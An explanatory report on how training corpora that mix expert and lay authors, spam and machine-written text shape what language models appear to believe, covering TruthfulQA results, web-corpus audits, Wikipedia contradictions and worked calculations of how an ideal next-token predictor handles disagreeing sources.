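# Mixed and Conflicting Sources in Training Data: How Authors of Different Expertise Shape What Language Models Believe

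## How a model's beliefs come from many authors

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text, called its corpus. The corpus includes text by physicians, hobbyists, advertisers, novelists, propagandists and, increasingly, other language models. These authors know different things and often contradict one another, and nobody settles their disagreements before training begins.

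Many people say that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis, but reference works list this as a common misconception and report that nothing in particular happens. Text collected from the web contains both answers. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis. This may simply be because people repeating the claim outnumbered doctors correcting it in the training data, but one answer from one model fits several explanations, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

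### What training rewards

Before a model receives text, software cuts it into tokens rather than letters or words. Tokens are short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. It gets the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Cracking your knuckles causes", it might put 30% on "arthritis", 5% on "no" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token the author wrote slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus.

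The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. In words, it is the model's average surprise at the text, where surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. As a formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here x is a piece of text, p is the distribution that the corpus comes from, p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x, and E is an average. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the loss into a sum with one term per token. If the author wrote "arthritis" and the model had given it a probability of 30%, that token adds about 1.2 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 5%, it would have added about 3.0. Researchers often report perplexity instead. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, explains that cross-entropy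 is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures carry the same information.

This formula has no term for truth, so a rheumatologist's sentence and a stranger's forum post enter the loss in the same way. Ordinary pretraining text does not label claims as true or false, and it rarely identifies its source reliably. Some pages name their authors and some authors mention their profession, but a scraped paragraph often includes neither, and anyone can claim to be a doctor. The model has to infer what kind of person wrote a passage from the passage itself. Developers choose which documents enter the corpus, partly with quality filters, but the model normally receives the remaining text without the reasons for keeping it.

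After pretraining, developers fine-tune the resulting base model on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. A common variant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Raters can mark down false answers, so their judgements about truth can affect what the model learns at this stage. The chat products most people use have been through both stages, which makes it hard to tell from their answers alone what pretraining did.

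A model's output also depends on temperature, which controls how a separate step picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 60% and "nothing" 40%. At temperature 1, the two answers appear at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become about 69% and 31%, and at 0 the answer is always "arthritis". A user who only sees answers at temperature 0 can't tell from the output that the model gave "nothing" a 40% probability.

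### What it means for a model to believe something

In this report, a language model believes a claim to the extent that it answers questions, draws inferences and assigns probabilities as if the claim were true, across different wordings. For example, a model only partly believes that knuckle-cracking is harmless if it says so when asked but then advises a pianist to give up the habit to avoid arthritis. Whether a model believes anything in the way a person does is a hard question, but most experiments on training data can be done without settling it.

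Three measurements bear on belief in this sense, and they can disagree.

A model's output is the easiest evidence of its beliefs to collect and the least stable. On the questions that Lin and colleagues wrote, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful answers 20% of the time with its default prompt, 58% when the prompt instructed it to be truthful, and 12.5% when the prompt contained examples of someone answering like a conspiracy theorist. The weights were identical in all three cases, so anyone who treats output as belief would have to conclude that a few lines of prompt changed what the model believed.

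Researchers can get more detail from the model's probabilities by writing out a true answer and a false one and computing the probability the model assigns to each. This recovers the 40% that is hidden at temperature 0. The method works best on base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated, meaning that roughly 70% of the answers it gave a 70% probability were right. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training naturally produces this calibration and that later training may disrupt it. Even in a base model, though, a sentence's probability depends on its phrasing as well as its content.

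A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. To find out what they encode, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. They run the model on statements whose truth they already know, record the activations, train the probe to separate true statements from false ones, and test it on statements it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model contains information that correlates with truth, even when its output is false. But the model may not use that information when it answers, and the probe may have detected something other than truth, since a classifier can use anything that correlates with truth in its examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested representations of truthfulness on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, and concluded in its subtitle that they "rely on superficial resemblance".

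Philosophers dispute the word "belief" on other grounds. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the quickest argument in its favour, which is that models can tell you the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a system can represent something without believing it, because a belief is a particular kind of representation, one that is correct only if it is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that researchers infer beliefs from activations and behaviour without a rigorous account of what would count as one, and they propose conditions that such a representation should meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the problem of instability, since it is doubtful that an internal representation is a belief if it does not steadily guide behaviour from one prompt to the next. The operational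 definition leaves the philosophical question open, but it requires consistency across wordings to address this last problem.

### Imitative falsehoods

Language models produce false statements for more than one reason. When asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 gave 14812, which is too small by about a factor of ten. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better model would make the mistake less often. Gaps in the data also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model will make things up even if its training corpus contains no false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

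The knuckle answer is a different sort of error. Lin and colleagues call it an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely under the training distribution, typically because people often write it. The training objective favours this mistake, so on this account a model that learns to predict its corpus better should repeat the falsehood more.

Lin and colleagues built the TruthfulQA benchmark to test this. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people would answer each question wrongly because of a misconception. The team tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. A separate score records whether the answer is informative.

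Out of every model and prompt in the original tests, the best result was the 58% above, and only 21% of answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant with internet access reached 94% and 87%. The finding that made the benchmark famous concerned size. Larger models were generally less truthful, the reverse of the usual pattern. Lin and colleagues report these results for GPT-3 with the default prompt:

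| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column matters because the smallest model owed much of its truthfulness to answers with little content. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it explained what a mirror is, while the largest model said you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and useful barely changed after the first increase in model size, while the share that were confident, relevant and false grew.

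Lin and colleagues tested whether larger models did worse because they imitated misconceptions or because the wording of the questions confused them. They changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but removing the misconception. For example, GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China, but correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Larger models did better on these control questions. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the results little, and a separate family of models, which had not been used to select the questions, also did worse as size increased. This is good evidence for imitation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later survey of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as "Unwanted Imitation". The evidence is still indirect, because Lin and colleagues inferred the cause from the models'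 behaviour rather than from a count of how often each falsehood occurs in the training data.

These results are now dated, and an appendix to *TruthfulQA* already covers newer systems that did better by different methods. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences and gave WebGPT a web browser. Gopher was trained on a corpus filtered more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Anthropic trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers, and without that training, larger models again scored lower. Evans, Chua and Lin published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* in January 2025, and the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the gain came from fine-tuning.

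Fine-tuning does not always produce this gain, however. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after RLHF in the models it tested. Most of the drop came from the first step, in which the model learns to copy example answers. The effect presumably depends heavily on which kinds of answers the examples encourage.

More surprisingly, the 2025 post reports that base models, which have no fine-tuning for truthfulness, also now seem to improve on TruthfulQA as they get larger. If that holds, models no longer repeat more human errors as they get better at predicting human text. The simple account, in which models repeat popular errors because the people who believe them outnumber the doctors who don't, would then need revision. Evans and his co-authors say they are unsure what the trend looks like when models write their own answers.

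There are also reasons to distrust recent scores. One is contamination, where test questions leak into training data; *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that found signs of it for TruthfulQA. Another is the multiple-choice format. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that simple rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. The 2025 post responded to Turner's finding by introducing a version with one true and one false answer. It argued that models had probably not exploited the flaw, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version than on the old. This is weak evidence, because a blind guess succeeds half the time with two options and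 at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

The new version has a different problem, which is that a model can often pick the true answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the answer choices alone, and it reached 83%. Some of that could reflect real knowledge, since many answers are complete sentences that a model can judge without the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by using a classifier that relied only on six surface features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and the number of negations. The classifier still picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, against 50% for chance. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with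 only 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues concede that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. When they pruned the benchmark until the cues nearly vanished, 14 open models kept largely the same ranking, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than the absolute scores. The 2021 result is even less open to this criticism, because the models wrote free-form answers and people judged them.

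### Three things a model might do

Return to the knuckles, and suppose that 70% of the passages that address the question say arthritis and 30% say nothing happens.

The model might reproduce how often each answer appears in its training data, which is called frequency matching. It would then give the arthritis answer a probability of about 70%, regardless of who wrote it and what else they got wrong. At temperature 0, it would always give this majority answer.

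It might instead separate the authors. Passages in the style of a medical review continue one way and passages in the style of a chain email continue another, and a model that has learned the difference predicts both better. Its answer then depends on which kind of author the prompt resembles. (The persona hypothesis takes this further and proposes that models represent whole clusters of authors who share a style or a set of beliefs.)

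The model might instead favour the true version, and assign "nothing happens" a probability well above its 30% share even when the prompt offers no hint about the author. The loss does not directly reward this, so it could happen only if true claims were somehow easier to learn than false ones, for example because they fit better with the rest of the corpus.

TruthfulQA results alone cannot show which of the three explanations is right. In 2021, larger models were less truthful, seemingly because they repeated claims that were frequent in their training data. Truthfulness also ranged from 12.5% to 58% depending on the prompt, which suggests that a model can imitate different authors. Base models later improved, which would fit a pull towards the truth if contamination and cleaner corpora do not explain it. A model could also do all three to different degrees on different topics. To separate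 these effects, researchers need corpora in which they know who wrote what, and how often.

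## What web training data contains: quality, expertise and contradictions

Developers rarely have such records for the text they train on, and a corpus of hundreds of billions of words is too long for anyone to read. Researchers therefore audit corpora with software that counts what it can recognise, such as websites, duplicates, kinds of page and signs of machine writing. These audits show fairly well where the text comes from but reveal much less about how often it is wrong.

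### From web crawl to training set

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion page captures per scan between 2019 and 2026. In these archives, every page still has its web address and the date of the visit attached.

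Software then extracts the main text from each page. Only 58% of the captures that Visokay and colleagues counted yielded at least 500 characters. Extraction can remove information about the source, because a byline or publication date is often outside the main text.

The next steps are language identification and simple cleaning rules. A well-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 scan. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists its main rules. The builders kept a page if a classifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being in English. They deleted lines that did not end in punctuation or had fewer than three words, and threw out pages with fewer than five sentences or with any word from a blocklist of obscene terms. The rules other than the blocklist cut the scan's 1.4 trillion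 English tokens to 198 billion, and the blocklist cut them further to 156 billion.

Deduplication removes repeated text. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, had exactly the same text as another document. In the web corpus OSCAR, the most frequent duplicate was a notice about registering to log in, which appeared 1.8 million times. Deduplication also changes how often a claim appears. If 400 websites copy one article about knuckles and arthritis, the corpus ends up with one copy and no sign that the article was popular, whereas if 400 people make the same claim in their own words, all 400 versions stay.

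Many developers then apply a quality filter. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ones. FineWeb-Edu is a small classifier that predicts how educational a larger language model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Neither filter checks whether a page's claims are true.

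Finally, developers add books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedias. Dodge and colleagues give the mixture for GPT-3, which was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% a second collection of web pages, 8% each from two collections of books, and 3% English Wikipedia. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a broadly similar mixture of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% from the web, plus code, papers and mathematics. Its developers kept only about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, the pages that scored at least 3 for educational value. They did not check for overlap between their two web collections, so a page in both can appear twice in the corpus.

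The author's identity is usually the first detail to be lost, if it was recorded at all. Dodge and colleagues note that web text often lacks this information and that the date of writing is often impossible to obtain. They instead used the date when the Internet Archive first saved a page, but the Archive had saved only about 65% of the web addresses in C4. The address is kept for longer. Five of the ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined still included it, and the developers of *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, stored every batch of text with its source, a language tag and a quality score. But ordinary pretraining leaves the address out, so even perfect records normally don't reach the model.

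### Who writes the text

Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent archive contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website. Wikipedia, large newspapers and open-access scientific publishers were also among the largest sources. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, which means much of their text may be machine translation, some of it from scanned paper. About 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India has tens of millions of English speakers but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

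A ranking like this makes a corpus look more scholarly than it is. Elazar and colleagues found that even the largest site in C4 supplied less than 0.05% of it, with the rest spread across a very large number of small sites. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a corpus of three trillion tokens, likewise lists Google's patent archive, *Nature* and the publisher Frontiers as its largest web sources, yet 63.6% of its web documents come from .com addresses. The pattern depends on how a corpus is assembled, though. The preprint server arXiv accounted for more than 12% of RedPajama because RedPajama's developers deliberately added scientific papers.

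Wettig and colleagues dealt with the long tail by ignoring site names and classifying the pages themselves. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained a small classifier to copy its labels. They then ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 92% of the time. They also worked out what the mixture would become after each of the two quality filters:

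| Format (% of corpus) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Before filtering, blogs and comment sections together make up 31% of the text, five times as much as academic writing and knowledge articles, the category that includes Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu reverses the balance, to about 21% against 25%. DCLM-fasttext increases both groups, to about 38% and 12%. Two respected filters applied to the same pages therefore produce very different mixtures of authors. (What this does to the resulting models is a matter for the section on filtering.)

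A page's format is only a rough guide to its author's expertise, since a rheumatologist and a faith healer can both write personal blogs. Wettig and colleagues define a knowledge article as one written in a neutral style and published on a moderated platform or by a reputable source. These criteria are a better guide to expertise, but the classifier can apply them using only a page's web address and text.

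Filters can also remove expert text by accident. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist had excluded and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The corpus therefore underrepresents some authors for reasons unrelated to their reliability.

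Spam also survives cleaning. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) measures it using a tokenizer, which builds its vocabulary from frequent strings. If a gambling slogan gets its own token, the slogan must be common in the corpus. The researchers train a tokenizer on a sample of a corpus, sort the tokens by kind of content, and use their frequencies to estimate how polluted the corpus is. They cite users' reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, inserted Chinese gambling phrases into its output during ordinary programming tasks.

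### Machine-written text

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues could find machine-written text mainly by looking for translated patents, and they predicted that its share would grow. Visokay and colleagues have measured that growth in about 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026.

Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated and sometimes miss AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues scored every page with one detector and every English page with a second. They estimated the rate of false alarms from scans made before 2022, when almost no page should have contained AI-generated text, and the rate of misses from text of known origin. Their statistical model let these error rates vary, for instance by language, and included the resulting uncertainty in the final figures.

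An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 27.5% on the least connected websites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and 11.6% on the most connected.

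This estimate has two limitations as a description of training data. It counts a page by a doctor who had a chatbot correct her grammar the same as a page no person ever read, so it measures style better than expertise. It also covers crawled pages before any filtering. A filter that keeps encyclopedic and academic pages might lower the share, but one that selects text resembling GPT-4 conversations could raise it.

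Estimates of the share of machine-generated text vary widely by platform. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work that put the share at roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, and about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. These figures come from different detectors and methods, so the differences between them are hard to interpret.

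Developers also add machine-written text deliberately. In the corpus for *Limite 1B* (2026), a model specialised in mathematics, about 40% of the filtered web portion is synthetic rewrites of pages from the same crawl. A rewrite can keep a claim but change the prose around it. If models tell authors apart by style, they may have trouble distinguishing a careless forum post from a careful review article after a single model has rewritten both.

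### Kinds of conflict

Two passages in a corpus can disagree for several reasons, and only some disagreements have a single true answer. ConflictBank, a 2024 benchmark by Su and colleagues, attributes conflicts to misinformation, change over time, or ambiguous language. Disagreement among experts doesn't fit these categories and needs a separate one.

Error is the simplest case, where the truth does not depend on who is asking or when. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) examines a Wikipedia snapshot in which the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which makes him 34. One of the articles must be wrong, and a birth certificate would show which. The knuckle myth is also an error, as is misinformation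 that somebody deliberately adds to a corpus.

Some passages contradict each other because the facts changed, though each was true when its author wrote it. The New York subway fare was 5 cents from 1904 until 1948, when it rose to 10 cents, so "How much is the fare?" has a definite answer only for a given date. This is a problem for models because their training text often lacks dates. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of the pages in C4 come from 2011 to 2019 and the rest from earlier, but the text of an old page may not show that it is out of date.

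Some apparent contradictions arise because two people or things share a name. One Wikipedia passage gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859, and another gives 1805. Both are correct, because the first is about a half-brother of the gun designer John Browning and the second is about their father. Semnani and colleagues report that all the automated systems they tested often confused people or things with the same name, so a count of contradictions that relied on software alone would be too high.

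Experts sometimes disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Wikipedia's article on hieroglyphs dates the oldest deciphered Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A Wikipedia list puts it at about 2690 BC, in the 27th century, and a third article gives "28th or 27th century". Semnani and colleagues count this as a numerical inconsistency, but it could equally reflect real uncertainty about early Egyptian dates. A true date exists, but nobody can use it to grade a model's answer, so the best available answer is probably the range.

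Other expert disputes have no single true answer even in principle. Zoologists have long disagreed about whether giraffes are one species or several, partly because they define a species differently, and either answer could be true under the right definition. An experiment that scores models on whether they prefer the truth therefore has to use the first kind of conflict, or at least fix the date, the person and the definition in advance.

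### Contradictions within Wikipedia

The audits of C4, RedPajama and the other web corpora count websites, formats and duplicates but not contradictions, which would require comparing the meaning of every claim with every other. Semnani and colleagues made the search manageable by limiting it to English Wikipedia, which developers trust enough to add to their corpora separately.

The researchers took the 1 November 2024 version of the encyclopedia and split articles into atomic facts, which are short statements that can be verified individually. For each fact, a program called CLAIRE searches the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against it. CLAIRE uses a language model that alternates between searching and reasoning, so it can look up an unfamiliar term or work out which of several people a passage refers to before searching again. It then scores how likely the fact is to conflict with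 something else in the encyclopedia.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradicting another passage, and human reviewers confirmed 23. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. If that interval holds for the whole encyclopedia, between 38 million and 122 million of its facts contradict another passage.

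The interval accounts only for random sampling error. CLAIRE can also miss contradictions, which is why Semnani and colleagues present 3.3% as a lower bound. It probably misses a fair number, since it was only moderately good at distinguishing inconsistent facts from consistent ones on a separate test set. Semnani and colleagues also report more inconsistencies in history articles than in mathematics articles, but that comparison uses flagged claims rather than confirmed ones, and 44 flagged claims across many subjects are too few to establish much.

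Most of the contradictions are mundane. In a larger collection of 331 confirmed cases, 55% concerned numbers, and about two fifths of those were off by one, often in a date. Differing definitions accounted for 11%. Numerical slips are scattered errors, meaning that the wrong answers differ from one another, whereas the knuckle myth is a single false claim that many authors repeat. This distinction becomes important in later experiments.

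The rate of contradiction also differs from the rate of error. When two passages conflict, one of them may be correct, so some of the 3.3% are true facts that a false passage contradicts. But if every article repeated the same mistake, CLAIRE would not flag it. The figure also doesn't apply to the open web, where no community of editors tries to reconcile one page with another. The contradiction rate there is presumably higher, but this study doesn't show by how much.

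Contradictions in Wikipedia affect how researchers test models as well as how developers train them. FEVEROUS, a dataset for fact-checking systems, relies on Wikipedia for its answers. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported. A system that disagrees with one of these labels may have found the contradicting evidence rather than made a mistake.

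### Share and influence

All these audits depend on access to the corpus or at least a description of it. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Companies that release their models' weights often disclose little more. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 criteria. Three of the 14 releases whose developers also shared substantial data and code met the criterion for describing which domains the text came from, and none of the 27 that offered little beyond the weights did. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but later Llama reports give only broad descriptions or shares by category. Estimates of how much Reddit or Wikipedia text a current commercial model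 has learned from are therefore mostly guesswork.

Even with full access to a corpus, a source's share of the text is an imperfect measure of its influence on the model. Developers can repeat some sources during training and use only part of others. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, an open corpus, are duplicates, mainly because its creators deliberately repeated the sources they valued. A source's overall share also does not show how much it contributes on each topic. A small medical site might supply one millionth of a corpus but most of its text about a rare disease, leaving the model few other sources on that subject.

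Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting a corpus with a model's behaviour. They gave a question-answering model pretrained on C4 a set of 294,000 questions, each comparing people from two ethnic groups, such as which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to choose favourable answers for "Jewish" and unfavourable ones for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in text from the *New York Times* and absent in text from Al Jazeera. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a model reflects its sources' attitudes in proportion to how much they write. But Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link, which would require changing the text and retraining the model.

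## What next-word prediction implies when authors disagree

Retraining is expensive, and the results are hard to interpret without a prediction to compare them with. The training loss is simple enough that we can work out on paper what a very good predictor would do with authors who contradict one another. Its predictions would depend less on the share of authors who are wrong than on whether they make the same errors and whether their writing distinguishes them from authors who are right.

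The main example is a set of 100 invented documents that each say what cracking your knuckles does to your hands. Forty correctly say that it does nothing in particular, and sixty name some harm. Each use of the example makes different assumptions about who wrote the documents and which harms they name.

### The best predictor copies the mixture

Suppose the documents look the same up to the point where the answer comes. The model then has to divide its probability between "nothing" and the harms. For the moment, treat the harms as one answer. If the model gives "nothing" a probability of q, its average loss on the answer is

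$$-0.4\ln q - 0.6\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 1.42 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.67 at q = 0.4, where it is lowest. A model that put 90% on the truth would therefore have about twice the loss of one that copied the proportions in the text.

The same holds for any number of answers. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts:

$$H(p,\hat p) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor, and training can't change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the ideal learner matches the text's probabilities.

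Those probabilities come from many authors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the result as a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_i g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, f_i(y|x) is the probability that author i would continue with y, and g(i|x) is the chance that author i wrote x. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers the simpler case in which every author is equally likely to have written any text. The ideal model then averages the authors' probabilities, and at temperature 1 it can't do better than the best author.

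The weights g depend on the amount of text, not on the number of people or their credentials. Someone who posts about knuckles fifty times gets fifty times the weight of a rheumatologist who posts once, and a rheumatologist who never mentions knuckles gets no weight. The weights also change with the topic. As Abreu and colleagues point out, a lawyer is more likely than other people to comment on a question of law, so a passage about contracts is more likely to be by a lawyer even before any legal jargon appears.

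The mixture formula describes a learner with unlimited data that can represent any function. Real models have neither advantage, but Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a weaker kind of matching from them. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements a model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale everything so that the total is still 1. If this lowers the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. At a minimum of the loss, the model's total probability for those statements should therefore equal their total share of the text. This guarantees the right total for a large group of statements, but the split on any one question can still be wrong. A model could give the knuckle myth too much probability and some other myth too little.

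### Scattered and shared errors

The mixture formula gives the probabilities at temperature 1. At any other temperature T, the sampling step raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability before rescaling.

Suppose the sixty wrong documents split evenly over six harms, with ten each for arthritis, swelling, a weak grip, crooked fingers, numbness and brittle bones. These are scattered errors. At temperature 1, the right answer has a probability of 40% and each harm has 10%. At 0.5, the right answer has

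$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2+6\times 0.10^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx 73\%$$

At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the model always gives the right answer, although most of its sources are wrong.

Now suppose that all sixty wrong documents say arthritis. At temperature 1, the right answer still has 40%, but at 0.5 it has

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2+0.60^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.52}\approx 31\%$$

and greedy decoding always gives arthritis. Lowering the temperature helps with scattered errors and does harm with a shared one. An audit that reported only the error rate, 60% in both corpora, could not predict which of these would happen. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature in their proofs, so their figures at 0.5 would differ, but the two formulas agree at temperature 0.)

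However, a model assigns probabilities to strings of text rather than to claims, so a correct claim that people phrase in many ways can lose to a less common claim with fixed wording. If the forty correct authors use five unrelated phrasings equally often, each phrasing has only 8%. In the scattered case, a harm that has 10% and always appears in the same words would then be more probable than any of them.

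### Inferring the author

So far the model has had no way to tell one author from another. Real documents contain clues, such as vocabulary, spelling, citations and the other claims on the page. Let c be a clue of this kind. Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that author i wrote the text:

$$g(i\mid x,c)=\frac{g(i\mid x)\,P(c\mid i,x)}{\sum_j g(j\mid x)\,P(c\mid j,x)}$$

P(c|i,x) is the probability that author i would produce the clue. The ideal learner replaces the old weights with these updated ones because the clue is part of the text it conditions on.

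Keep the shared misconception, so that forty documents say nothing happens and sixty say arthritis, but suppose that experts wrote twenty of the documents and laypeople wrote eighty. Of the experts' documents, 18 are right, and of the laypeople's, 22. Suppose also that a certain clinical style appears in 90% of the experts' documents and 10% of the laypeople's, which makes it nine times likelier from an expert. Then 18 expert documents and 8 lay documents have the style. In a document with the style, the chance of an expert author rises from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%, and the probability of the right answer becomes

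$$\frac{18}{26}\times\frac{18}{20}+\frac{8}{26}\times\frac{22}{80}\approx 0.623+0.085\approx 71\%$$

The calculation assumes that the style reveals only which group an author belongs to, so experts who are right use it no more often than experts who are wrong. In the 74 documents without the style, the same method gives the right answer a probability of about 29%. The average over all 100 documents is still 40%, because the model has only learned which documents are more likely to give the right answer.

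| Case | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, no style clue | 40% | 73% | right |
| Shared misconception, no style clue | 40% | 31% | wrong |
| Shared misconception, clinical style | 71% | 85% | right |
| Shared misconception, no clinical style | 29% | 15% | wrong |

Training rewards this kind of inference because it helps the model predict what the author will write, whether or not the author is right. With the style clue, the lowest possible loss on the answer falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

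In this example, the right answer becomes as likely as the wrong one when a clue is only 2.25 times as likely to appear in an expert's writing as in a non-expert's. If advertisers learn to write in clinical prose and the ratio falls to 2, the right answer drops to 48% and greedy decoding gives the wrong answer again. Machine rewriting of web pages could also lower the ratio. A model that assigned 100% probability to the document having an expert author would give the right answer 90% of the time at temperature 1, because two of the twenty experts are wrong.

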